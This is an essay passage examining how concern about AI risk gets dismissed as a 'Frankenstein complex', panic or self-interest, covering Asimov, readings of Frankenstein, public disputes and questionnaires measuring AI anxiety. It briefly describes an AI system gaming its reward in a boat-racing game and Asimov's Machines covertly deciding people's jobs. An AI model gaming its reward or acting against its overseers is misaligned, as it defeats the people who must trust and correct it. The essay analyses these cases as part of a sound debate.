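Asimov wanted to replace the old plot with robots that people need not fear. The anthropologist Morton Klass was not fully persuaded. In *The Artificial Alien* (1983), he reads the stories as a direct attempt to answer whether robots will destroy us or remain our servants, but says that Asimov "carefully avoided" a fundamental problem. Klass takes his statement of the problem from a character in Robert Heinlein's novel *Friday* (1982), who remembers the laws of robotics as a wonderful basis for fiction but asks how anyone could put them into practice, and why an intelligent, self-aware thing that isn't human would be loyal to human beings.

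Klass is right that Asimov offers no method. Asimov stipulates a brain that would stop working before it could break the First Law. But the stories show how much depends on that stipulation. Calvin asks Bogert what keeps a robot obedient when it is stronger and cleverer than its owner, and answers that only the First Law does.

Klass also cites a line from "The Evitable Conflict", that the Machine "is only a tool after all", as an example of the period's confidence that people could handle technology. The speaker is Hiram Mackenzie, who helps govern the northern part of the world. Mackenzie turns out to be wrong, because the Machine has been deciding which people keep their jobs.

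A defender of Asimov can reply that the safeguards in his stories fail because fiction needs trouble. In *The Complete Robot*, Asimov recalled that he had only wanted to sell the stories to magazines, to help pay his college tuition and to see his name in print. Elsewhere he said he was relieved that the laws were ambiguous enough to keep supplying plots. The failures in his stories are therefore not forecasts, and Yudkowsky's objection to fictional evidence applies to them too. A defender can add that the characters respond to failure by improving the engineering. After the lost robot's attack, the staff at the base destroy the other modified robots and go back to using normal ones.

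That is a fair defence of Asimov, but it doesn't help people who use his phrase as a dismissal. Calvin trusts robots more than anyone else in *I, Robot* does, and calls them "a cleaner, better breed than we are". Yet she wants to destroy sixty-three of them as soon as she learns that someone has weakened the safeguard in one. Both her confidence and her alarm depend on how well the safeguard works.

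### Two readings of *Frankenstein*

Asimov, who compared Victor Frankenstein to Faust, took Mary Shelley's novel as a warning against making beings like Victor's creature at all. The text supports this reading. Victor tells the explorer who rescues him to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". Shelley herself wrote in her introduction to the 1831 edition that any human attempt to imitate the Creator's mechanism would be "supremely frightful".

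Victor's remark is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because he has a motive to blame knowledge itself. If knowledge caused the deaths of his brother, his friend and his bride, he is less responsible for what he did with it.

In the second reading, Victor is very much to blame. He runs away on the night the creature comes to life and does not speak with it for about two years. The creature teaches itself language, approaches people and is driven off. Inbinder, in *Frankenstein Reformed*, quotes its complaint that its maker formed a monster "so hideous that even you turned from me in disgust", and contrasts this voice with the grunting figure in most of the films. The creature says that it was benevolent at first and that misery made it a fiend. It asks for a companion and offers to leave human society for good. Near the end, even Victor admits that he owed the creature happiness and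 well-being, as far as he could provide them. Asimov knew this part of the plot, since his own summary has the monster turn on the scientist "in his misery", but he still drew the moral of Faust from it.

One episode doesn't fit neatly into either reading. Victor agrees to make the companion and has nearly finished when he begins to worry about what she might do. She has promised nothing, so she may refuse the terms that the first creature accepted. She might be worse than he is. The pair could have children, and their descendants might endanger the human race. Victor tears her apart in front of the first creature, who takes revenge. Victor's fears about her are risk claims about what a second creature could do, and they have little to do with blasphemy or with how well he would treat her. Because he destroys her, neither he nor the reader learns whether the claims were true.

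### From a fear to a duty

Recent writers on AI have mostly adopted the second reading. Patricca (2026), in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, writes that Victor's great failure was walking away from the creature, not making him, and concludes, "We are Victor now." Greenbaum and Gerstein (2025), in *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein’s fateful mistake?*, say that popular culture misreads Shelley and that her lesson is that people should not abandon the dangerous things they create. In TIME, Luzzi (2026), in *AI’s Frankenstein Moment*, argues that the novel can help people understand and address AI, which is nearly the opposite of treating it as the source of a delusion.

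On this reading, people who invoke "Frankenstein" are accusing a maker of neglecting a duty, not describing the state of mind of a nervous public. That accusation can be investigated by asking whether a company tested its system before release, monitored it afterwards, kept the ability to switch it off, and paid for the damage. The company cannot rebut the accusation by attributing its accusers' fear to films.

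The same reading can also draw attention from the danger itself. Garzón (2026), in *Have we lost control over AI?*, calls the monster a convenient story that distracts us from the doctor. He points out that the people who warn of human extinction have the greatest financial incentive to keep building AI, and that share prices have risen during years of such warnings. He takes lost jobs, concentrated corporate power and climate damage seriously, but thinks the idea of AI killing us is outlandish. His suspicion of the companies may be justified, but their carelessness would, if anything, make a loss of control more likely.

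Shelley's plot may also make the duty look easier than it is. Her creature starts out benevolent, so a kinder Victor might have prevented the murders. But an AI system can be misaligned without being neglected, because a developer can watch it closely throughout its training and still give it the wrong goals, or be unable to tell which goals it has. Nobody abandons the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", but when Byerley asks the director of research to have his staff check them for faults, the director replies that no human being could, because each generation of machines designed the next, ten times over.

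## How the label and its variants are used in public debate

In "Little Lost Robot", Bogert gives his diagnosis of Calvin to the general who must decide what to do about the robots. People who dismiss worries about AI today also usually address third parties, such as legislators or newspaper readers, rather than the worried person. They rarely use Asimov's phrase and instead talk about "paranoia", "hysteria", "technopanic" or "fear-mongering". They use these words to make different accusations, namely that the worried person's mind is working badly, that the worry comes from novels and films, or that the person has something to gain by spreading it. Many writers combine these accusations. The accusation matters less if the writer also answers the claim that AI could escape control, because readers can then ignore the insult and judge the answer.

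### Alleging a fault in the mind

*Irrational AI-nxiety*, a 2017 article in the online magazine Quillette, tries in unusual detail to explain fear of AI psychologically. The author, a psychologist, was responding to warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. He wrote that very smart people can be very wrong, and that "their paranoia is a form of cognitive bias owed to our evolved psychology".

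According to this explanation, strangers were often dangerous before there were courts and police, so natural selection favoured people who reacted to slight signs of unknown minds. Someone who found an abandoned campsite was right to be wary, and more so if it had twenty sets of tracks or a sophisticated weapon. On this view, the same reaction also explains why people imagine that aliens would cross a thousand light-years to molest them, and why the dead in ghost stories turn into psychopaths. AI is then one more unfamiliar mind, and people who fear it are like visitors on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, whose palms sweat although they are completely safe.

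The story is plausible, but it rests on analogies rather than experiments. The visitors' fear is a mistake only because engineers made sure the glass would hold. Nobody has done the same for advanced AI, so the comparison assumes, as Asimov's diagnosis did, that the machine is known to be safe. The author also grants that fearing other people is sometimes reasonable. If the instinct evolved to detect capable agents with unknown aims, it is not obviously misfiring when it responds to a capable AI system whose aims nobody can determine.

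The essay also argues that intelligence doesn't bring violence with it, since pandas, sloths and whales are far smarter than wasps and no more aggressive. It describes aggression as a complicated adaptation that takes evolution thousands or millions of years to produce and would not appear in a machine by accident. People bred dogs to be clever and tame, and the author expects them to do the same with AI, which "will have whatever emotions we wish to give it".

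These are reasonable answers to someone who expects machines to hate us. They are much weaker against the misalignment claim, because that dispute is about whether developers can reliably give a system the character they want. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has similarly argued that nobody has any reason to build a desire for control into a machine. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that research suggests such drives appear anyway, for game-theoretic and economic reasons.

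The essay claimed that one kind of AI resembles bits of the nervous system and "can do almost nothing", while another kind, which doesn't resemble it, can win at chess and diagnose diseases. This was already out of date. AlphaGo, which used neural networks, had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and today's chatbots run on neural networks too. Readers could at least check this claim and find it wrong, but they had no way to check whether Hawking had inherited a suspicion of campsites.

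Yampolskiy quotes a blunter diagnosis from a 2017 paper by Braga and Logan. They wrote that only someone "unable to understand the nature of human intelligence" could imagine a computer with more wisdom or intuition than a person, and added that they meant no insult. They also argued that only humans can have curiosity, imagination, purpose and humour, among other things. Yampolskiy replies that most safety researchers are not worried about whether a deadly superintelligence has a superior sense of humour.

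### Alleging that the fear comes from fiction

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, used to give an annual Luddite Award, named after the nineteenth-century English textile workers who smashed machinery. In December 2015 it nominated "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, including Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. Other nominees included opponents of genetically modified food and several states that had banned red-light cameras (ITIF, 2015).

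ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, described something close to the Frankenstein complex without using the term. According to The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015), he said that "paranoia about evil machines" had existed in popular culture for more than 200 years and persisted largely because books, films and music were full of it. He mentioned *Ex Machina* and that year's *Terminator* film. ITIF had given the same explanation six months earlier in *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), its announcement of a panel discussion on the subject.

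Atkinson did address the danger itself. IBTimes UK (2015) quotes ITIF's view that fully autonomous machines may or may not be possible but are indisputably "a long, long way off", so it was too early to worry about Skynet (the computer in *The Terminator*) becoming self-aware. Gizmodo Australia also quotes an estimate of "more like a century than a decade". Atkinson feared too that frightening talk would cut off funding for AI research, and asked what legislator would want to be known as the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race.

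Russell and Tegmark (2015) published the first reply, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, three days after the nominations. They objected that Atkinson never supported his claim that safety research was unnecessary. AI researchers surveyed about when superhuman AI would arrive gave answers ranging from fairly soon to never, so the timing was plainly debatable. Russell and Tegmark called self-awareness a red herring. They also pointed out that investment in AI had reached a record high during two years of public argument about its dangers. They had a stake in the matter, because Musk had recently put $10 million into the kind of research they were defending, but anyone could check the investment record.

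Russell and Tegmark noted that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the field, had warned about superhuman machines, and argued that calling such people Luddites would make the word meaningless. This is a good reply to the label, but it doesn't show that the warnings were correct, because even great technologists can be wrong about technology.

The alarmists won ITIF's Luddite Award in January 2016 with 27% of the public vote. ITIF (2016) accused them of stirring up "fear and hysteria", but Atkinson conceded that Musk and Hawking were not themselves Luddites. He complained that they had given aid and comfort to people who were, and had frightened policymakers. This accusation concerns the effects of a warning, so it could be fair even if the warning is true.

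*Nature* defended Musk and Hawking in an editorial that April. *Artificial concerns?* (Symons, 2016) quotes the editorial's view that machines might improve themselves beyond human control and have interests that don't align with ours. The editors said this extreme scenario "cannot be discounted", but that it was misleading to treat every concern about AI as a version of it. They also raised mass surveillance and permanent unemployment, which were useful examples against ITIF because concern about them couldn't be blamed on *The Terminator*. But the passages Symons quotes give readers little help in judging whether AI could escape control.

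ITIF returned to the subject in June with *"It's Going to Kill Us" and Other Myths* (2016), which described the critics as "driven by fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance" and compared AI systems to shovels and tractors. In a HuffPost column, *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, Atkinson called it a sad commentary that the public had become "so technophobic" as to take sci-fi claims seriously. This time he gave reasons, arguing that computer chips were improving more slowly, that progress outside deep learning (the training of large neural networks) was modest, and that machines were too different from minds to match them. He added that even if someone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, people would keep control of it, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe".

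He may have been right about areas outside deep learning, but deep learning turned out to be the area that mattered. His argument about control assumes that developers can tell in advance whether a system is safe, and that they will hold back if it isn't. These are the two assumptions that people who worry about AI doubt most.

People who trace fear of AI to fiction don't always hold frightened people in contempt. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford opened *Fear Not The AI* (2015) by calling Frankenstein "an enduring icon, but a misleading one". He argued that a self-driving car has no chance of deliberately killing its passenger if its designers are smart. But he also thought that "we can trust the nay-sayers" to keep AI from becoming Frankenstein, and that fear of crashes was a useful check on simple AI systems. On this view, the worriers help make the technology safe, so it would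 be unwise to treat their fear as something to cure.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, gives a different history. It traces "today's imaginary catastrophes" to the threat of nuclear war and the films made after 1945. It also argues that nuclear weapons are the only technology yet built that could cause an existential catastrophe. Most people who warn about AI could agree, because they are worried about systems that nobody has built yet. The history is also an odd one to use against them, because if people learned from the bomb to expect catastrophe from new technology, they learned it from a danger that the essay itself calls real.

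### Reading the signs of panic

Thierer's word "technopanic" returned in May 2024, in the primer by Weiss-Blatt and colleagues. Since they grant that a technology can set off a technopanic and still be harmful, they are not offering the label as a refutation. They offer it as a description of how people talk, and list signs by which readers can recognise it in a piece of writing:

- religious-sounding language about godlike technology or the end times
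- repeated references to dystopian films and television, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against the machines
- calls for sweeping controls, which may include surveillance of research or military action
- a tendency to ignore the costs of the rhetoric and the proposals

The items on this list don't show whether a writer is right about AI. Warnings about nuclear war in the 1950s would have shown several of them, since they came with apocalyptic language, frightening films and demands for international control. The last item is the most useful, because ignoring downsides is a fault in reasoning and not just in tone. But it doesn't clearly fit the primer's first example, Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*. Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by bombing a rogue data centre. He openly accepted some risk of nuclear war to get it and thought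 that risk was justified. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is much less likely will find his conclusion appalling, so the disagreement is about how likely catastrophe is.

Some of the primer's examples fit the word "panic" well. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that "panic is necessary" because people can't deal with a threat to the whole species without getting worked up. Other examples are arguments, such as the one by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He argued that competition among AIs would favour selfish ones, much as evolution does, and that people have incentives to give AI systems more and more power. The primer quotes this as extreme rhetoric without explaining what is wrong with it.

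The best evidence against the worriers concerns how many of them there are. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and tens of thousands of people signed it. Two researchers, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, interviewed some of the early signatories. Most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line. The signatures therefore shouldn't be counted as independent forecasts of extinction. But the interviews also make panic a poor explanation of why these people signed.

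### Alleging self-interest

The primer also covers what people gain by sounding the alarm. Weiss-Blatt distinguishes "AI Panic Marketing", in which companies advertise a product's power by calling it dangerous, from "Panic-as-a-Business", in which nonprofits raise money to prevent doom. The primer quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that if you want people to think your work is powerful, it helps to make them fear it. It reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing people to work on "rogue AI". Newspapers gain as well. An editor at the *Guardian* said that his article on the worst AI could do drew five times as many readers as the one on the best. Another researcher, Kyunghyun Cho, said the people who offer to save us from doom have a "savior complex", a phrase that uses the same noun Asimov borrowed for "Frankenstein complex".

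These incentives exist, and they may explain how a warning came to be so prominent, though not whether it is true.

The best-known quarrel of this kind began in 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a conference in Berkeley that he was "deeply afraid". In the published text, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) remembers being frightened as a child by shapes in the dark, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he switched on the light. With AI, he says, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature" that we made ourselves. A reader looking for a Frankenstein complex could easily find one here, since Clark describes being afraid of something humans created.

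But Clark also gave reasons. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published a video of an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The system was supposed to win races, but its training rewarded points, so it kept driving through a high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the course. Clark thinks training a chatbot to be helpful involves the same problem, because developers can only reward something that roughly matches what they want. He added that AI tools were already writing substantial parts of the software used to build their successors. He said none of this depended on whether the systems were conscious.

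Other parts of the speech were weaker. Clark said that a system that is increasingly self-aware will "surely eventually" start thinking about how it would like to be designed, but he gave no evidence for that certainty. He also psychologized his opponents, saying that many people "desperately want to believe" that the creature is a pile of clothes and that some were spending tremendous amounts of money to convince everyone else.

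David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X on 14 October. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into passing rules that it could easily follow but its smaller competitors could not. Sacks did not mention the boat or any of Clark's other reasons in the post.

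Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril", and praised remarks by the vice president. He also listed Anthropic's work with government agencies, as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported. Anthropic had answered an accusation about its motives by defending them, and Clark's account of how AI systems go wrong dropped out of the argument.

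In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reported Sacks's view of the risk, which the post had left out. Sacks believed that predictions of AI destroying humanity and replacing most workers had proved wrong, and that AI was improving gradually in a competitive market. That is a substantive answer to Clark that people could have debated. Albergotti himself thought AI's persistent failures at simple tasks meant it would need human supervision for the foreseeable future.

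If Albergotti is right about their sincerity, Clark was not lying, but he could still be mistaken, and he could also profit. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but called the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway. Sacks's charge may also be true without counting against the warning. A carmaker with excellent brakes might lobby for a strict braking standard to hurt a rival whose brakes are in fact bad.

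In August 2026, Sacks again called Amodei's strategy regulatory capture, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). (A DMV is the American state office that licenses drivers.) Another critic in the same article blamed Amodei for the public's dim view of AI, which had fed opposition to new data centres, and asked him to present a more positive image. That request concerns how Amodei's warnings affect business, but whether he should grant it depends on whether the warnings are true.

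### Who used the phrase itself

Yampolskiy's survey collects dozens of dismissive expressions that, he says, a vocal group of sceptics applies to concerns about AI. They range from "alarmism" and "magical thinking" to "nerd Apocalypse", and "Frankenstein complex" appears near the end of the first long list.

Yampolskiy's source for the phrase (his reference 36) is *Countering the Frankenstein Complex*, which L. McCauley presented at a 2007 symposium on robots that assist people. McCauley used the phrase for the general public's fear of human-made technologies that enter what people consider God's domain, which is close to Asimov's complaint about Faust. He set out to give historical evidence that the fear existed and reasons for thinking it unfounded, and to suggest how AI researchers might calm a public afraid of "homicidal robots". He also accused several people, whom he didn't name, of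 building their reputations partly by encouraging the fear. But he supported the label with an argument, and he applied it mainly to the public rather than to the researchers Yampolskiy wants to defend.

Other items on the list also look different in their original sources. "Fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance" comes from ITIF's 2016 report and "luddite" from the announcement of its award, so one think tank supplied several of the insults. Yampolskiy takes "crypto-religious" from a Wikipedia article. He credits "neo-fear" to *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a paper whose title suggests concern about AI risk. The list shows that there are many dismissive terms, but not how many people use them or whether those people also gave arguments.

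### Diagnosing the sceptics

Yampolskiy objects to these labels but also uses some of his own. He calls people who reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use, "AI Risk Deniers", and compares them to people who deny climate change. He accepts that "skepticism" is a fairer word for doubts about future superintelligence, since nobody can test it yet. When he explains why people become sceptics, he makes the same three accusations against them that they make against people who worry about AI.

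Yampolskiy attributes AI risk skeptics' views partly to biases such as optimism bias and confirmation bias. He cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that some people may reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. He also thinks many AI researchers suffer from "Terminator-aversion" and associate every mention of AI risk with Hollywood. Finally, he accuses skeptics of self-interest, writing that AI researchers and companies have careers and stock options that depend on unobstructed development. He compares them to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe.

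All of these explanations could be true of a sceptic who is right. Yampolskiy prefaces them by calling sceptics very smart, ethical and "otherwise wonderful people", but politeness doesn't make a diagnosis a better argument. He also writes that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. On that view, if a reader has studied it and still has doubts, Yampolskiy would question either how well they studied it or how sharp their mind is.

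His account of the companies' interests is also hard to reconcile with the primer's. Yampolskiy expects AI companies to play down the danger to avoid regulation and extra costs, while Weiss-Blatt expects them to exaggerate it because fear advertises the product. Both can cite real examples. But if a company's interests can explain both alarm and reassurance, we can't infer much from them about how dangerous its product is.

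Yampolskiy is also inconsistent about consensus. He defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", by which he mostly means the views of people who work on AI safety. Later, he answers the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried by saying that facts don't depend on votes, and that 2 + 2 = 5 would still be wrong if every mathematician believed it. The second position is better, and it leaves him without grounds for calling people deniers merely because they dissent.

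In his favour, most of the paper answers objections to AI risk one by one. Some replies are good. He answers the claim that we can always switch a dangerous system off by pointing out that nobody can simply switch off a computer virus, which is far less capable. Others are hardly replies. He says that several of Cegłowski's arguments, including the one about the lazy roommate, are too weak to be worth describing, and refers readers to other people's answers. He also admits, as few people on either side of these disputes have, that he would benefit professionally if AI safety flourished, and he proposes that scientists from outside the field should judge the evidence.

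Stuart Russell has a milder form of the same habit. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Russell describes "deniers" whose reasoning is sometimes wishful thinking. But he adds in the same sentence that some of their objections are more substantial, and he says he is going through them because the issue deserves a public debate of the highest quality.

### How often the label stands alone

Of the dismissals of AI risk described here, only Sacks's 2025 post made an accusation without any argument about AI. The technopanic primer comes fairly close, since it mainly criticizes the rhetoric, motives and policies. In 2015 Atkinson added a forecast but didn't support it. By 2016 he was giving arguments, and the Quillette article, Benford, Braga and Logan, and McCauley gave them too. So some people who call the fear irrational also argue that it is mistaken. A more common failing is to answer the wrong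 claim, by arguing that machines won't be conscious or hostile when the warning was about misaligned goals.

These cases are hand-picked, so they cannot show how often people in public debate use the label without addressing the risk. Essays and think-tank reports are easier to find than sneers in comment threads or committee rooms, and they have more room for arguments, so this set probably makes dismissals look better argued than they usually are. It may also include too many famous quarrels, which tend to start with an insult and could bias the set in the other direction. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of statements that use these words over a fixed period, and have readers who don't know the study's purpose record whether each speaker also addressed the risk.

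## What scales of AI fear measure, and when a fear counts as a phobia

Commentators who call people worried about AI paranoid or hysterical have seldom examined them, but psychiatrists and psychologists have criteria for deciding when a fear is a disorder and questionnaires for measuring fear of AI. If worry about AI were a psychological defect, their work should show it.

### The criteria for a phobia

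The diagnosis closest to "technophobia" in the current edition of the DSM, the DSM-5-TR, is specific phobia. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, lists seven criteria:

1. The person has marked fear or anxiety about a specific object or situation.
2. The object or situation almost always provokes the fear immediately.
3. The person avoids it, or endures it with intense fear.
4. The fear is out of proportion to the actual danger and to the sociocultural context.
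5. The fear persists, typically for six months or more.
6. It causes significant distress, or impairs the person's work, social life or other important functioning.
7. No other mental disorder explains it better.

Many people who worry about AI would not meet these criteria, even if the danger is small. For example, a researcher might think that advanced AI could escape human control, but use chatbots all day without fear and sleep well. She would not have a phobia, even if she had hugely overestimated the danger.

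A man might give up his phone, panic when a colleague opens a chatbot, and lose his job over it. A clinician could probably say that the chatbot was not about to hurt him, and diagnose that fear. But he might also believe that people will lose control of much more capable systems within twenty years. To call that belief disproportionate, the clinician would need to know how likely it is to come true, and experts disagree about that.

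If she did have a sound estimate, it would already answer the risk claim, and the diagnosis would add nothing to the argument.

Treatment raises the same difficulty. According to StatPearls, all forms of therapy for a specific phobia aim to help the patient recognise that the feared thing is not dangerous. In exposure therapy, the patient faces increasingly frightening versions of it while practising ways to stay calm. The man might learn from an afternoon with a chatbot that chatbots don't hurt their users, but he would learn nothing about systems that nobody has built yet.

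Some people who use the language of disorder also give an estimate of the risk. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, write that films such as *I, Robot* have fuelled "mass hysteria around robot-induced doomsday". They cite forecasts in which superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. They conclude that the threat of a complete takeover is low.

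Those figures are evidence against certainty that AI will kill everybody. But whether a fear is proportionate depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. Passengers who learned that their plane had a 3% chance of crashing would get off, and no psychiatrist would diagnose them with a phobia. The experts' figure is also about eight times the superforecasters', so the same level of alarm could be excessive by one estimate and reasonable by the other. Hilliard and colleagues also describe misaligned AI as a first step towards humanity's loss of agency, which fits poorly with treating fear of it as mass hysteria.

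### How researchers build a questionnaire

To measure a fear, researchers usually write many statements about it and ask a first group of people how far they agree with each one. They drop the statements that people misunderstand or can't tell apart, then give the rest to a larger sample. They use factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which answers tend to rise and fall together. If answers about losing a job form one cluster and answers about humanoid robots form another, the researchers treat them as separate dimensions.

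They also check that the statements within a cluster agree with each other. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, for *k* statements whose answers have an average correlation of *r*:

*alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

A long questionnaire can get a high alpha even if its statements measure somewhat different things. Three statements must have an average correlation of 0.75 to reach an alpha of 0.9, which most researchers consider very good, but twenty-one statements reach 0.95 with an average correlation of only 0.5.

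Finally, researchers test validity, meaning whether the scale measures what they say it does. They might check that it predicts what it should, or that it differs from scales of other things. None of these checks can show that a fear is excessive, because they don't establish how much fear is warranted.

### Asking people how afraid they are

One of the simplest measures comes from the communication researchers Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, who named their subject "fear of autonomous robots and artificial intelligence". They took four items from the Chapman Survey of American Fears, which asked a national sample how afraid they were of a long list of things. As Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, report, the items were:

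- "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions"
- "Robots replacing people in the work-force"
- "Artificial intelligence"
- "People trusting artificial intelligence to do work"

People answered on a four-point scale from "not afraid" to "very afraid". Liang and Lee concluded that about a quarter of the US population had a heightened level of this fear.

If the calm researcher answers these questions literally, she will say she is not afraid, and the results won't show that she believes AI is dangerous. If she takes "How afraid are you?" to mean "How serious is this?", she may answer "very afraid" and be counted in the fearful quarter. Nobody reading the results could tell how she had interpreted the question. Kieslich and colleagues add that the items mix robots with AI, and general fear with a specific fear about jobs.

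The sociologist Paul McClure used the same annual survey, with 1,541 respondents, to study what he called technophobes. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* (2017) reports that more than a third of the sample met his definition, and that these people were much more likely to have anxiety-related mental health problems. But McClure said that people in some occupations "may legitimately fear" losing their jobs to machines, so a person with a legitimate fear of unemployment could count as a technophobe in his study. He added that the fear was real whether or not the technology would make anyone's job obsolete.

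### The AI Anxiety Scale

Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang published the AI Anxiety Scale in 2019, and researchers have since translated it into several languages. People rate 21 statements from 1 to 7. The statements form four groups, which cover learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, humanlike machines, and what Wang and Wang call "sociotechnical blindness", which includes fears that people will misuse AI or that it will get out of control. The scale has high internal consistency. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of oncology nurses, gives the original alpha as 0.96 overall and more than 0.9 for each group.

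Many of the statements in Wang and Wang's questionnaire begin with "I am afraid that", a phrase English speakers also use to introduce bad news, as in "I'm afraid that the shop is closed". The phrase can affect whether a worry is counted as anxiety. *Born to Fear the Machine?*, a study of genetic and environmental influences on attitudes to AI, also used a different scale about robots, which separates personal unease ("Robots scare me") from "rational worries", such as "Robots may make us even lazier". Wang and Wang's questionnaire has almost the same statement about laziness, but with "I am afraid that" in front, and agreeing with it raises a person's anxiety score.

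The name "sociotechnical blindness" also implies that the frightened person has missed something. It comes from an argument by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio. According to Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, they thought that misunderstanding fuels AI anxiety, in particular a habit of picturing autonomous machines and forgetting the people involved with them. That may be true of many people, but later researchers have treated the scores as evidence of such misunderstanding. The study of oncology nurses says that the scale captures "misconceptions about AI autonomy and malfunction", and *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a meta-analysis, says that this group of statements reflects beliefs about people's lack of knowledge of AI. Yet the statements don't test knowledge, so an engineer who has watched a system malfunction can give the same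 answers as someone who has never heard of machine learning.

Suppose the calm researcher gives the top rating to all four statements about misuse and loss of control, and the bottom rating to the other seventeen. Her total is 45, on a scale that runs from 21 to 147, so she looks relaxed. But she has the highest possible score on "sociotechnical blindness", and someone who followed those descriptions would conclude that she is anxious because she doesn't understand AI.

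### Separating threat from fear

Kieslich and colleagues designed their scale to avoid this confusion. They argue that a person first judges whether something threatens her, and feels fear only if she also thinks she can't cope with it. If a loan applicant learns that an AI system will decide her case, any fear she feels probably comes from working out what it could do to her, rather than from the computer itself. They borrow the example of a tiger, which frightens people much less in a zoo than in the wild. A zoo visitor stays calm because he is relying on the cage, not because he thinks tigers are harmless.

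In their questionnaire, people rate how threatening they find AI systems that recognise something, predict it, recommend an action, or decide on one. Researchers fill in the specifics for the subject they are studying, as in AI systems "that recommend a medical treatment". People answer separate questions about how afraid, frightened and anxious they feel.

In 2019 Kieslich and colleagues tested the scale on 891 members of a German online panel, whom they randomly assigned to questions about loans, hiring or medical treatment. The sample was not representative, and 82% had the highest German school-leaving certificate. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher ratings meant more fear, people gave an average of 1.8 to an AI system that detects diseases and 2.3 to one that recommends a treatment. A system that decides on the treatment scored 4.0, and one that decides whom to hire scored 4.4. People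 feared AI mainly when it made the decision, and the researchers hypothesize that this was because humans would lose autonomy.

People who saw more threat also reported more fear. The paper calls the effect small, but it estimates the effect separately for each of the four functions, and people who found one threatening tended to find the others threatening too. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that someone who rates all four functions one point more threatening will report about three quarters of a point more fear. Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the study can't show that seeing a threat causes fear. Frightened people may also judge things to be more threatening.

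The calm researcher can answer this questionnaire accurately by giving fives for threat and ones for fear. But the published version asks about loans, hiring and medicine, so it doesn't measure whether people who expect humanity to lose control of advanced AI are frightened by that prospect. Researchers could find out how many are by putting that danger in the blanks.

### Is AI anxiety an illness?

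Clinicians who have written about AI anxiety since 2025 mostly decline to call it a disorder. Jo, a psychiatrist in South Korea, describes it as a stress response that can worsen problems a person already has. There is little evidence that it causes mental illness. In one survey of 217 Romanian adults that Jo cites, stress from AI accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety, but the survey used a general measure of stress from technology and couldn't show whether the stress caused the anxiety or the reverse.

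Jo asks clinicians to separate valid concerns from fears that are persistently out of proportion to the threat. If a translator fears for her job, a psychiatrist can do this reasonably well by finding out what is happening to translators. A psychiatrist can also recognise a patient who has lost touch with reality, such as a man convinced that a chatbot is sending him secret orders through advertisements. But there is no such check for the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Jo links that fear partly to a tendency to interpret uncertain events as catastrophes and partly to warnings from prominent experts, so a patient who has it may be catastrophizing or may simply have listened to the experts.

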